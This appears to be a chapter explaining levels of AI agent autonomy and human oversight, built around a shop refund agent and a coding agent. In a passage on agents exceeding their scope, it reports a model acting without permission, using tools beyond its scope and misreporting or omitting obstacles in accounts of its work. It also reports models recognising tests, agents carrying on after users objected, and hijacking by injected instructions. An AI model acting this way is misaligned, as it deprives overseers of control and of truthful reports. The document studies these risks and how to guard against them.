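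The boundary depends on whether anyone really checks, which can be hard to see from outside. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79.0% of accepted pull requests by people working with AI in open-source projects received no review or comment from anyone else. The contributors may have read the code carefully before submitting it, or not at all. At the company that He and colleagues studied, some pull requests began to go through AI review and automatic approval late in the study period, so a change could reach the product without any human reviewer reading it.

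A system that runs one program without review isn't yet an agent, because it takes only a single step. It becomes one when it works in a loop, reading each result and writing its next program in response. An employee who wants to prevent a mistake then has to limit what the programs can do before the first one runs.

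## Restricted agency, where the system acts within set limits

Suppose the shop tries out an agent on its British customers. The agent can look up orders, search the policies, pay refunds and write to customers, within limits the shop sets in advance. One of its first cases is the broken vase.

### The agent loop

The agent starts with a goal, such as "Resolve this request according to our policies", and the customer's message as its first observation. A language model reads both and chooses an action, which it writes as a tool call. Other software runs the call and adds the result to the model's input. The model then chooses again, and this repeats until it chooses to finish or the software stops it.

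| Step | Tool call | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Find the customer's order | A glass vase, £38, delivered yesterday |
| 2 | Search the policies for "damaged item" | Policy A, which asks for a photo |
| 3 | Search the policies for "broken glass" | Policy C, which gives the money back immediately |
| 4 | Pay £38 | Payment sent |
| 5 | Write to the customer | Message sent |
| 6 | Finish | The loop ends |

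The model chose step 3, a second search, because the order showed that the vase was glass and policy A didn't mention glass. Nobody had written that search into the program. This pseudocode compares the loop with two simpler arrangements.

```
SINGLE GENERATION
draft = model(request)
show draft to an employee

FIXED WORKFLOW
order  = find_order(request)
policy = search_policies(request)
draft  = model(request, order, policy)
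show draft to an employee

AGENT LOOP
history = goal + request
repeat up to 20 times:
    action = model(history)
    if action is "finish": stop
    if action is within the limits: result = run(action)
    else: result = "refused"
    history = history + action + result
pass the case to an employee
```

In the fixed workflow, a programmer has decided that the system will run one policy search, whatever the result. Such a workflow is easier to test than an agent because it can follow only a few paths, so it might be the better choice for a shop whose requests nearly all fit one pattern.

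Mitchell and colleagues reduce a multi-step agent to two lines of code, which run the next step for as long as the program should continue. They contain no limits. The version above adds a maximum of 20 steps and a check before each action. Both additions are ordinary code, which the model can't change unless one of its tools lets it.

### What the shop can restrict

| Restriction | Refund example | What can still go wrong |
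|---|---|---|
| Tools | The agent can pay refunds but can't change prices | It pays the wrong people |
| Data and accounts | It sees only the orders of the customer who wrote | It reveals an address to someone impersonating that customer |
| Spending | It can pay £50 a refund and 200 refunds a day | It refuses refunds that customers are owed |
| Time | It has 20 steps or ten minutes for each case | It makes a serious mistake in the first minute |
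| Environment | For the first month, it works on copies of old requests | Live requests contain problems that the copies didn't |
| Irreversible actions | Each payment stays pending for an hour | Nobody looks at it during that hour |

*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) ranks agents on five levels by what they can reach and change. At the lowest level, a system works only with the text it receives. The second level adds safe local tools, and the third adds read-only access to outside sources. At the fourth, the agent can make changes that are easy to undo, such as creating a draft record. At the fifth, it can make payments, submit final documents or change official records. Safin and Balta stress that whether an action can be undone depends on the action itself, not on who authorised it, so a manager's approval does not make a payment easier to recover.

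Their remedy for irreversible actions is "write staging", in which the agent creates a provisional record and a separate step makes it official. The shop's one-hour delay is a simple version. It gives people time to cancel a bad payment, but it doesn't help if nobody checks the payment before it goes through automatically.

Whether an action is reversible can be a matter of judgement. In one of Safin and Balta's two worked examples, a public organisation uses an agent to sort incoming documents, summarise them and email each one to the right department. Safin and Balta counted the emails as reversible and decided against staging them, partly because recipients could correct mistakes. That seems reasonable when a colleague gets the wrong document, but it would be a bad assumption for the shop, which might send one customer's address to another. The same email tool may therefore need stricter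 limits when it sends messages to strangers.

Safin and Balta also argue that the more independently an agent works, the less it should be able to change, because people have fewer chances to correct its errors. An agent that scans new laws and posts briefings can run with little supervision because it can't alter any official record. An agent that can send formal notices might need a person to trigger each one. This makes sense, but Safin and Balta describe the trade-off only qualitatively and leave measurement to future work, so a shop can't use it to calculate how much tighter the limits should be if an employee stops approving payments.

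### Enforced limits and instructed limits

The shop could impose its £50 cap by writing "Never refund more than £50" in the agent's instructions, which makes a larger refund less likely but doesn't rule one out. The shop could also build the cap into the payment tool.

```
function pay_refund(order, amount):
    if amount > 50 or refunds_today >= 200: return "refused"
    send the payment
    refunds_today = refunds_today + 1
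```

Limits can be built into the tools a model uses, which Safin and Balta call "tool fencing". A fence can restrict what a tool can reach, such as one set of documents, or the values it accepts, such as refunds up to £50. If the model requests a refund of £5,000, the tool won't pay it. Because the check is in the tool, it works however the model behaves.

The difference between a limit the model is told to follow and one enforced outside it matters most when someone is trying to mislead the model. Mitchell and colleagues describe "hijacking", in which a malicious third party instructs an agent to send out confidential information. The shop's agent reads messages from strangers, and one of them might include an order to ignore the refund policy. The model might follow that order instead of its original instructions, but a limit enforced outside the model would still apply.

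One weakness of limits enforced by software is that they can cover only what software can check. A program can easily compare an amount with 50, but "Pay only if the policy allows it" requires someone or something to understand the policy. The shop could have a second model judge each payment, but that model would make errors of its own. In practice, most agents need both enforced limits and instructions. It makes sense to enforce the few limits whose violation would do serious harm and leave the many small judgements to instructions.

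The other weakness is that limiting what a system can reach doesn't make its work correct. Safin and Balta's second example is a system that matches people's projects with public funding. An agent turns each funding programme's written criteria into executable rules, and nobody approves the individual rules. The rules run in a sandbox, so they can't contact outside systems. But even with the sandbox working perfectly, a badly written rule could lead the system to tell an eligible applicant that they don't qualify.

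Tools can also be riskier together than separately. An agent that can both read addresses and send messages can disclose those addresses, which it couldn't do with either ability alone. A tool that runs any program is an extreme case, because it can do the work of many tools that the shop chose not to provide. Limiting an agent with this tool requires restricting the environment in which its programs run.

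### A robotaxi and a coding agent

A driverless taxi might serve only the mapped parts of a city. This limit is fairly easy to enforce. The booking software can refuse other destinations, the route planner can leave out unmapped roads, and the operator can easily monitor whether the car has left the area.

Within the area, the limit gives much less protection. The car may have to brake for a child in under a second, and nobody can undo a collision. Even stopping on a fast road may cause a crash. Heavy snow or a burst water main can also make a mapped street unsafe for the car, so the operator needs limits on conditions as well as places.

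Suppose a coding agent is restricted to one project, where it can edit files in one folder and run programs in a sandbox. Programmers can easily undo most of its mistakes because they usually keep earlier versions of their files. They can also stop the agent halfway through an edit without much harm.

A coding agent's boundary is much harder to secure than a robotaxi's. If the folder contains a password for the live customer database and the sandbox allows network connections, a test that the agent runs could change real records. The agent's code may also end up on the company's servers, where the sandbox no longer applies. Unlike a parked robotaxi, a coding agent that has finished its work can still cause problems outside its boundary, because the program may contain its mistakes when someone installs it.

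Both systems have restricted agency, but they need different precautions. The robotaxi's safety has to come mostly from how well it drives within its boundary. The coding agent's owner can tolerate more mistakes inside the project but should check carefully for ways the agent could act outside it, starting with passwords and network access.

### Twelve steps at 99% reliability

The vase took six steps. A harder request, with a photo to inspect and a partial refund to work out, might take twelve. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, errors are independent and nobody corrects them, the chance that all twelve succeed is

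0.99¹² ≈ 0.89.

About 11% of cases would contain an error, or about 23 on a day with 200 such cases. To complete 99% of cases without an error, the agent would need to succeed about 99.92% of the time at each step.

Error recovery is the most important thing this calculation leaves out. If the agent notices and fixes half of its errors, the share of cases that go right rises to about 94%. If it fixes nine in ten, the share is nearly 99%. Recovery depends on the type of step, though. The agent can easily repeat a search, but if it pays the wrong customer, it may be unable to get the money back even if it notices the mistake. The shop would therefore gain more from improving the payment step than from improving the searches, although both count equally in the formula.

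Multiplying the success rates of the steps can give the right answer even when errors within a case aren't independent. It does if 99% is the chance that a step succeeds when all the earlier ones did. One error may lead to others, but those only affect cases that have already gone wrong. If 99% is instead an average over all cases, including those that had already gone wrong, the share without errors could be anywhere from 88%, if no case ever had two errors, to 99%, if the same 1% of cases went wrong at every step.

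Independence between cases matters much more. The shop can tolerate twenty-three errors a day if they are unrelated. But the same model handles every case, so an update that made it misread policy C could affect every broken-glass case on the same day. The average error rate is of little use in predicting this, so the shop also needs a cap.

### What a £10,000 cap covers

With limits of £50 a refund and 200 refunds a day, the agent can pay out at most £10,000 a day. Unlike the 89%, this maximum holds even if the agent is wrong every time. If each of the 23 faulty cases led to a wrong payment of £50, the shop would lose about £1,100 a day. A failure that affected every case could add up to £8,900 to that loss.

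The £10,000 daily cap works only if the code enforces it correctly. If the shop runs ten copies of the agent and each keeps its own count, the real limit is £100,000 a day. The cap also resets every morning, so a fault that starts on Friday could cost £30,000 by the end of Sunday. The shop's possible loss therefore depends on both the cap and how quickly someone notices the fault.

A cap on payments doesn't limit other kinds of harm. Without exceeding its cap, an agent could wrongly refuse every request, reveal a customer's address, or promise a replacement that the shop doesn't stock. Employees would have to sort out the mistakes, and some customers wouldn't come back. Limiting the agent's messages or its access to customer data might reduce these harms, but it would be hard to cap them in pounds.

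Caps also have drawbacks. Employees still have to handle refunds above £50, and on a busy day the 201st customer has to wait even if the claim is honest. Fraudsters may learn to claim £49. The shop could start with a low cap and raise it once it has a record of the agent's decisions, but a good record on £20 refunds is weak evidence of how the agent would handle £500 ones, which attract more determined fraud.

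### When agents exceed their scope

CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reports that in 2026, agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing reached outside organisations' real systems without authorisation. In late September, OpenAI decided not to release a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because it didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope.

According to Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, the model went ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission, and sometimes used external tools and services even when that might be unsafe. It also wasn't always honest about what it had and hadn't done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was worse than its predecessor in both respects.

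Jain described a trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding "laziness", or giving up when a task gets difficult. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models. *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) likewise reports that it had become more persistent. Persistence and obedience can conflict because an agent often can't tell a limit from any other obstacle. If the shop's payment tool returns "refused", the agent might have mistyped the order number, the bank's software might be down, or the refund might be too large. Trying another way is helpful in the first two cases but violates the limit in the third. The shop could reduce the confusion by having the tool return "Above your £50 limit. Pass this case to an employee." That message wouldn't stop a model that kept trying anyway, so the tool should still block the payment.

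The news coverage gives OpenAI's own account of the problem without test scores, so it's hard to tell how often the model exceeded its scope. Earlier in September, OpenAI said that GPT-6 Astra was better at staying within its authorised scope than the older GPT-5.6 Sol. If both statements are right, OpenAI's models got better at staying within scope with one release and worse with the next. A company that relies on instructions can't assume that they will work as well after an upgrade.

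OpenAI released a different version, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company had only recently resumed training its most capable systems, after cutting off their internet access. This enforced limit is blunt, and it suits training better than everyday use because many customers want an agent that can use the internet.

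It isn't clear how far GPT-6.2 Astra solved the problem. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), a safety report quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, describes the model as similar to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, which measure whether a model behaves as people intend, but more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reports on its work. The model also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, so the results may be a poor guide to how it behaves in ordinary use. The shop would do better to check the bank's payment records than to rely on the agent's summary.

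These events complicate the definition of this level, because an agent's agency is restricted only by limits that actually hold, and a sentence in its instructions may not hold. If the shop's agent can access the whole bank account and has only a note asking it to stay below £50, it could still lose everything in the account. Anyone assessing the agent should list what its tools would allow if the model did not follow any of its instructions.

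An agent that breaks a limit doesn't become a general agent. A refund agent that got into the shop's payroll system would still be a narrow agent. It might be unable to do anything useful there, let alone run the shop, but it could still do serious damage.

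## The person's role over an acting system, from operator to observer

Within the limits set on the shop's agent, a person might plan the work, answer the agent's questions, approve some of its actions or only read its logs. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), Feng, McDonald and Zhang describe five roles for the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. A developer can use the same model and tools to build an agent for any of the five, so they regard the role as a design decision.

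### One coding task in five roles

Suppose a programmer at the shop wants to let customers attach a photo to a refund request. The photos need a storage folder, and the quickest way to create one lets anyone on the internet open the files. Some photos will show the address label on a parcel. Customers and staff wouldn't notice the mistake, because uploading works the same whether the folder is public or private.

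The last column of the table adapts the design problems that Feng and colleagues list for each role.

| Role | Who plans | When the agent must ask | How the person intervenes | What typically goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | The person | Before any action it suggests | Does the work and calls on the agent when needed | The agent settles a matter of preference without noticing that it is one |
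| Collaborator | Both | When it gets stuck on its share of the work | Edits the plan, or takes over a task at any time | The person delegates the wrong tasks, or a handover fails |
| Consultant | The agent, with the person's feedback | When it needs preferences, expertise or access | Pauses the agent and requests changes | The agent asks at the wrong time or about the wrong things |
| Approver | The agent | When it can't continue, or before a consequential action | Approves or rejects | The person approves without reading, or the agent misjudges what is consequential |
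| Observer | The agent | Never | Shuts everything down | Errors build up before anyone notices |

As an operator, the programmer decides she needs an upload button, a folder and a page where staff can see the photos. The agent completes her lines of code and summarises the storage company's instructions when she asks. She creates the folder herself, so she will probably see the privacy setting. This role suits high-stakes work and people who want to learn, but it saves the least time.

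As a collaborator, she edits the agent's plan and divides the work, building the page that customers see and leaving the storage to the agent. She can inspect the agent's half or take it over, but she may have no reason to. Whether she finds the public folder depends largely on how she divided the work, and a new user can't easily tell which parts to keep for herself.

As a consultant, she comments on a plan that the agent wrote. The agent asks sensible questions about how large a photo can be and how long to keep it, but it doesn't ask who should be able to open the files. She can't edit its work directly, but if she thinks of privacy late, she can pause the agent and request a private folder. It may then have to rewrite the staff page as well.

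As an approver, she specifies in advance that the agent needs permission for anything that affects the live website. The agent makes every other choice. It eventually asks to run a long command that creates the folder and, through a single word, makes the files public. She approves it. Feng and colleagues also worry that an agent with aims of its own could gradually persuade an inattentive approver to accept risky actions.

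As an observer, she types the request and the agent plans, builds, tests and publishes the feature. If a login screen blocks it, it looks for another way. The log records that the folder is public, but she can't correct the setting. She can only shut the agent down, and by then strangers may have seen the photos. Feng and colleagues think the risks of this role may outweigh the benefits in most cases. Possible exceptions are closed test environments and work so complex that a person's input would make the result worse.

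These roles describe what a design allows people to do, which may differ from what they actually do. An approver who accepts every request has little more influence than an observer. In this framework, the user can also be another AI system, so an agent with an "approver" might run without any person approving anything. A company that wants to know who controls its agent has to look at how people use it.

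### How people supervise Claude Code

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined the user's role in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. At the time, the agent asked for approval before each action unless users changed the settings. Users could turn on full auto-approval and could interrupt the agent while it worked. The study divides the work into turns, each of which starts when the agent begins working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

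| Measure | New users or earlier period | Experienced users or later period |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full auto-approval | About 20% (fewer than 50 sessions) | Over 40% (about 750 sessions) |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% (around 10 sessions) | About 9% |
| Length of the longest turns | Under 25 minutes (autumn 2025) | Over 45 minutes (January 2026) |
| Interventions per session by Anthropic's own staff | 5.4 (August 2025) | 3.3 (December 2025) |

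The figures in the table are for the 99.9th percentile, so only one turn in 1,000 lasted longer. The median turn took about 45 seconds and hardly changed. The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January. Anthropic suggests this was partly because the number of users doubled, and partly because people returned from holiday projects to more narrowly defined work.

The agent also limited its own independence by stopping to ask questions. It asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on complex tasks it asked more often than people interrupted it. Of the agent's stops in a sample of 500,000 turns, 35% were to offer the user a choice between approaches, 21% to gather test results or other diagnostic information, 13% to clarify a vague request, 12% to ask for missing passwords or access, and 11% to ask for approval. In many of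 these stops, the user's role resembles a consultant's more than an approver's.

This is encouraging, but the number of questions doesn't show whether the agent asks the right ones. Anthropic acknowledges that the agent may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. In the photo task, an agent could ask five questions about file sizes and none about privacy.

The study also covered nearly a million tool calls by agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of them, and 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions. Human involvement fell from 87% of calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on complex ones. The figures for human involvement are probably too high, because the Claude model that classified the calls sometimes misclassified them as involving a person. Only 0.8% of the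 actions seemed irreversible, but that is still about 8,000 actions.

### Do people move from approving to monitoring?

Anthropic interprets the rise in both auto-approval and interruptions as a change of strategy. New users check each action beforehand, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run, watch it and step in when something goes wrong. The Decoder, a news site about AI, instead emphasises that experienced users don't intervene much more often. Both readings fit the numbers, since interruptions nearly doubled but experienced users still interrupted only about 9% of turns.

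The same pattern could appear even if nobody changed their behaviour. Suppose cautious users auto-approve 10% of their sessions and interrupt 4% of turns, while relaxed users auto-approve 50% and interrupt 10%. If three quarters of new users are cautious, but three quarters of those who reach 750 sessions are relaxed, auto-approval rises from 20% to 40% of sessions and interruptions rise from 5.5% to 8.5% of turns. The real curves could partly reflect this effect because they compare people with different amounts of experience, and many new users stop before they become experienced. The curves also include only people who joined after 19 September 2025. Those who reached 750 sessions by mid-February needed about five sessions a day, so they were not typical users.

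Experienced users may also choose different tasks. Anthropic notes that harder work would require more human input, and so more interruptions. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, suggests how much such differences matter. Each prompt set off about five actions in a typical novice's session and 12 in an expert's, or 2.4 times as many. After the researchers controlled for the type and value of the task, the month, the user's occupation and the model, each of the four steps from novice to expert added only 9%, so an expert's prompt set off about 1.4 times as many actions as a novice's. The curves for auto-approval and interruptions include no such adjustment.

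The product's default setting also makes the rise in auto-approval harder to interpret. Everyone started with manual approval, so auto-approval could only rise as people found the setting and adjusted it to their taste.

More interruptions don't necessarily mean more oversight, because some of the extra ones may replace refusals. A user who approves each action can reject a bad one when the agent asks, but a user with auto-approval has to interrupt to stop it. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users reject about 3% of permission prompts. If a turn contained three prompts, which is only a guess, and each had a 3% chance of rejection, about 9% of turns would include at least one rejection. A user who gave up those refusals and interrupted in four more turns out of every 100 would be correcting the agent less often than before.

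People also interrupt for reasons mostly unrelated to catching mistakes. In 17% of cases the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the person had received enough help to carry on alone. In 32%, the person was supplying missing technical context or corrections.

In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed the same 400 people over time, so that a change in who was still reviewing wouldn't be mistaken for a change in how people reviewed. Each person had reviewed at least ten pull requests from coding agents in open-source projects. The overall share of approvals rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. About 52% of reviewers became more approving, 28% became less so and the rest didn't change. The average number of comments per review fell from 1.01 in the first tenth of reviews to 0.79 in the last.

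Two other results make it less likely that the explanation is more lenient reviewing or easier tasks. In January 2025, reviewers approved agents' pull requests less often than people's (30.7% compared with 37.8%). By June, they approved agents' work about ten percentage points more often. The agents' pull requests also didn't get smaller, although size is a crude measure of difficulty.

Yu and colleagues think reviewers probably became habituated, because the reviewers approved more and wrote fewer comments. That argument is weak, since better code would also lead to more approvals and fewer comments. Yu and colleagues did not measure the code's quality directly, and they acknowledge that the agents may have improved.

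There is fairly good evidence that people let more of an agent's work through as they gain experience, but much less evidence that they replace approval with effective monitoring. A better study would follow the same users on tasks of similar difficulty and measure how many harmful actions they stop.

### The "deployment overhang"

Anthropic concludes that there is a significant "deployment overhang", meaning that models can handle more autonomy than they exercise in practice. One reason is that the longest turns grew steadily instead of jumping with each new model, which suggests that existing models could have worked for longer. Anthropic's staff also doubled their success rate on the hardest tasks between August and December 2025 while intervening less.

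Anthropic also cites a test by METR, an organisation that estimates how long a task AI models can complete. METR found that Claude Opus 4.5 could succeed half the time on tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. The 99.9th percentile turn in Claude Code lasted about 42 minutes.

As Anthropic points out, these two figures measure different things. Five hours is how long a person would need, while 42 minutes is how long the agent ran, and an agent might do five hours of human work in 42 minutes. The success rate also matters, because a model that fails half the time is not ready to work alone on a task where failure has serious consequences. A programmer who checks after ten minutes may be using the agent sensibly rather than underusing it.

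The steady growth in the longest turns is also ambiguous, because a gradual change in users or tasks could have caused it. The results from Anthropic's staff are stronger evidence, but the staff know the product unusually well, and a model judged whether their sessions had succeeded. The overhang probably exists for some easily tested programming work, but this is not enough to conclude that companies should supervise their agents less in general.

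Short runs are also common elsewhere. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 deployed systems, of which 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened and 74% relied mainly on people to evaluate the results. Some of the companies running these systems might be too cautious. But stopping after ten steps may be reasonable if an agent's errors are serious or hard to detect, even if the agent could usually manage 50.

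### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the tendency to approve requests with less thought as they pile up. The 3% rejection rate for permission prompts is weak evidence of it on its own, because most commands are probably harmless. But Anthropic found that people reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, which suggests they are willing to disagree when a request is easier to judge and seems more important.

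Anthropic also tested whether people catch dangerous commands. It hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. In each session, the researchers replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

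The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, so they may have been less careful than ordinary users. Anthropic also published the result to support a change to its product. Still, the testers missed about five in six dangerous commands even early on, before they had time to tire. If people generally miss that many, showing them fewer prompts might help, but the prompts also need to be better.

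Many prompts don't give the approver enough information to judge the action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files. Users had allowed actions without any prompt in 80 of them, and another 31 involved prompts that didn't explain what the command would do to the files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it lets any code in the script run. Some users faced hundreds of prompts in a session and decided turning them off was worth the risk.

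A history of approvals can therefore be misleading. The software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review when they were short of time. A company that gives an agent more freedom because of such approvals may be mistaking its users' tiredness for trust. Several participants also said that agents did more than they were asked to do, while staying inside the permitted workspace. An approver who only checks whether an action is inside the allowed folder would miss this.

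In August 2026, Anthropic made automated review of actions the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans, instead of asking the user to approve each one.

### When the person has to step in

Someone who no longer approves each action may still have to recognise a problem and take over. Psychologists studied this difficulty long before language models. In 2014, Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments comparing degrees of automation in areas such as aviation and industrial process control. They counted a system as more automated if it handled a later stage of the work, such as choosing an action instead of analysing information, or if it did more within a stage.

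| Outcome | Experiments | Average correlation with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness (understanding what is going on) | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload that people report | 12 | −0.24 |

More automation usually improved results while the system worked, but left people less able to do the job when it failed. People also tended to understand the situation less well, though five experiments showed this effect, four showed none and two showed the opposite. Workload tended to fall, but the drop was not quite statistically significant.

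Many of the experiments didn't report effect sizes, so Onnasch and colleagues ranked the conditions by which differences were statistically significant. The correlations therefore measure how consistently results improved or worsened as automation increased, not by how much.

The trade-off was sharpest when automation moved from analysing information to selecting an action. Across the six experiments that included this change, the correlation with performance after a breakdown was −0.90. If that result is reliable, the shop's employees would lose more skill when an agent starts deciding refunds than when software starts scoring refund requests for fraud. However, only two of the six appear to have measured performance after a breakdown, so the exact figure deserves little weight.

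Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that the kind of data in this meta-analysis can be used to predict performance in reasonably complex systems. They think complex systems differ in kind from simple ones and behave in essentially unpredictable ways. The participants were also mostly students. It seems safer to treat the meta-analysis as a warning that good everyday performance can hide a growing weakness than to use it to calculate how badly people will cope.

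An agent's errors may also be harder to notice than a complete breakdown. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, asked 36 people to complete programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly failed its checks, and sometimes passed them despite a hidden defect. Participants readily identified the visible failures but often missed the hidden defects while remaining highly confident. Some ran only generic checks that couldn't have revealed the defect, and others saw evidence of it but misinterpreted it.

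The programmer in the approver's or observer's role could easily do the same. She might upload a photo, see it appear on the staff page and conclude that the feature works. To discover that the folder was public, she would have to try opening the photo without logging in. In 12 earlier interviews by Dissanayake and colleagues, people described staying busy with an agent, approving commands and asking for fixes, without thinking about what it was doing. The time she spends with the agent is therefore a poor measure of her oversight.

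Such mistakes can spread widely. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) describes an agent from Lovable, a company whose product builds apps, that wrote a login check backwards, so it admitted only the people it should have blocked. More than 170 apps went online with the fault, and one exposed 18,697 user records.

People new to agents may not know when it's their turn to act. Shome, Krishnan and Das (2025), in *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, watched 31 novices use two commercial agents, OpenAI's Operator and Manus, to plan a holiday, make slides or budget $2,000. The participants used chatbots often, and most completed the tasks, which the researchers had kept simple. But 14 ran into at least one operational error, such as a website blocking the agent as a bot.

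Operator often froze without an error message when this happened. Some participants didn't realise that it had failed, and others blamed their own computers. During the slides task, Operator asked people to take over so that they could sign in to a website, but some thought it was asking them to make the slides. One complained, "I'm giving you a job, and you're throwing the job back at me." The takeover button worked, but the handover failed because these participants misunderstood their role.

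Participants also differed in how much of the agent's work they wanted to see. Some asked for regular updates, while others wanted only the finished product and found the logs overwhelming. Shome and colleagues tested beginners on products that have since changed, so some of these problems may have faded. But more experience wouldn't help much with an agent that freezes silently.

An attempt to intervene can also come too late or have no effect. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* counts 60 of 695 failures in which the chance to intervene passed before anyone could use it. In 42 cases at lower levels of autonomy, people recognised a problem but couldn't regain control. In 25 of these, the agent carried on or made matters worse after the user objected. For the shop, a button that cuts off the agent's access to the payment system would therefore be safer than typing "Stop" into its chat.

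### What is left for the person to decide

In Anthropic's analysis of 400,000 sessions, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as finished. They made only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change, and the agent made the rest.

This division is less reassuring than it sounds, because a model counted the decisions and the percentages weight them equally. Making the photo folder public would be one execution decision among dozens, but it is the one that could reveal customers' addresses. A programmer who made every planning decision could therefore still lose control of the most important outcome.

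She can regain some of that control by deciding in advance what evidence she will accept. For example, she can require a test that tries to open a photo without logging in. If the folder is public, the test fails visibly, and people in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment readily noticed that kind of failure. The agent can write and run the test, but she should read it, because an agent that misunderstood the requirement might also write a test that passes when it shouldn't.

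She can only ask for this test if she thinks of the risk, so knowledge of the work remains useful even when the agent writes all the code. Anthropic found that 15% of novices' sessions ended in verified success, which required hard evidence such as a passing test, compared with 28% to 33% of sessions with people of intermediate or greater expertise. The comparison adjusted for the type of task, but a model inferred both expertise and success from the same transcripts, which could exaggerate the link between them.

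Another decision is which actions should require a person's approval. For the photo feature, these would include publishing the website, deleting data and changing who can open a file. Even after changing its default, Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The approval request should describe the consequence in plain words, because a person is much less likely to approve "Anyone on the internet will be able to open these photos" by accident than a long command containing the word "public".

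Agents with similar accuracy can need different amounts of human review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two systems whose unaided accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work but 29.6% of the other's. This may be because some systems are better at indicating which of their answers are doubtful. A company choosing between agents should therefore compare how much review each needs as well as its accuracy.

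Finally, managers have to decide which jobs people should still be able to do without the agent. If the refund agent fails during the Christmas rush, employees who haven't decided a claim for a year may be slow and make mistakes. The shop could have each of them settle a few refunds by hand every week, including some difficult ones. This would take a little time while the agent works well, but it would keep them in practice and give the shop new human decisions to compare with the agent's.

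## General agency, where people set policy instead of tasks

Suppose the shop's owner hands over the returns operation with one instruction, "Run returns cheaply and keep customers." The agent that dealt with the broken vase followed policies people had written, but the new agent can rewrite those policies, change couriers or redesign the packaging, and it has to work out for itself which to do.

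### What general agency adds

The job needs breadth because returns involve consumer law, accounting, logistics and a lot of correspondence. The goal has no end point and no figure defines "cheaply", so the agent has to set its own subgoals, such as finding out why so many vases break, and adapt them if a courier goes bankrupt or the law changes. An agent with restricted agency may do some of this within its job, but a general agent has to do all of it across most domains.

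Chai and Railton contrast specialist agents with generalists. Specialists are often more accurate and reliable in their own field. AlphaGo, for example, could practise against itself and count its wins. A generalist has to adapt to an open world, where good tests are scarce and people may disagree about what counts as success. Chai and Railton consider it an open question how far larger models and more data alone can provide this adaptability.

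Even an ordinary goal can require a lot of planning. In another of their examples, a household robot that keeps the kitchen stocked has to learn what people eat, check the fridge, notice what is missing, order it and put it away. The robot chooses many subgoals and its job never ends, but it is still a specialist if it can only look after food.

People still supply the end goal at this level. Chai and Railton point out that humans and other natural agents also form and change their own end goals, which would be a further step for AI. The owner's policy can guide an agent that chooses its own methods, but it would have little influence over one that could replace its goal.

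### Why broad skill isn't enough

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) roughly means an AI system at least as capable as a person at most tasks. *Position*, a Google DeepMind paper (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2024), divides the path to AGI into "Levels of AGI" based on both how well a system performs and how wide a range of tasks it can do.

| Performance level | Compared with people | Narrow example | General example in 2023 |
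|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT |
| 2. Competent | At least as good as the median skilled adult | Detectors of abusive comments | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammar checkers | None |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | AlphaGo | None |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures | None |

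Level 0 is for software without AI, such as a calculator. "General" covers a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help. A general system is rated at a level only if it reaches that level on most tasks. In 2023, ChatGPT could write short essays at the Competent level, but Morris and colleagues rated it Emerging because it was worse at most other things. The systems have improved a great deal since.

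Morris and colleagues do not say exactly what share of tasks a system must pass. They expect it to be very high but probably below 100%, because people also have gaps in their abilities. This makes it easier to show that a system falls short of a level than to show that it has reached it, since a tester only has to find tasks that people can typically do and the system can't.

A chatbot that only answered one question at a time could be Expert at nearly everything and still belong at the generation level of the five-level scale. Its tests would measure how well it does tasks that somebody else picked, but running returns also involves noticing which tasks need doing. A system might pass exams in contract law and logistics but never ask why one courier breaks so many vases. Another system with mediocre skills might take on the whole job and do it badly.

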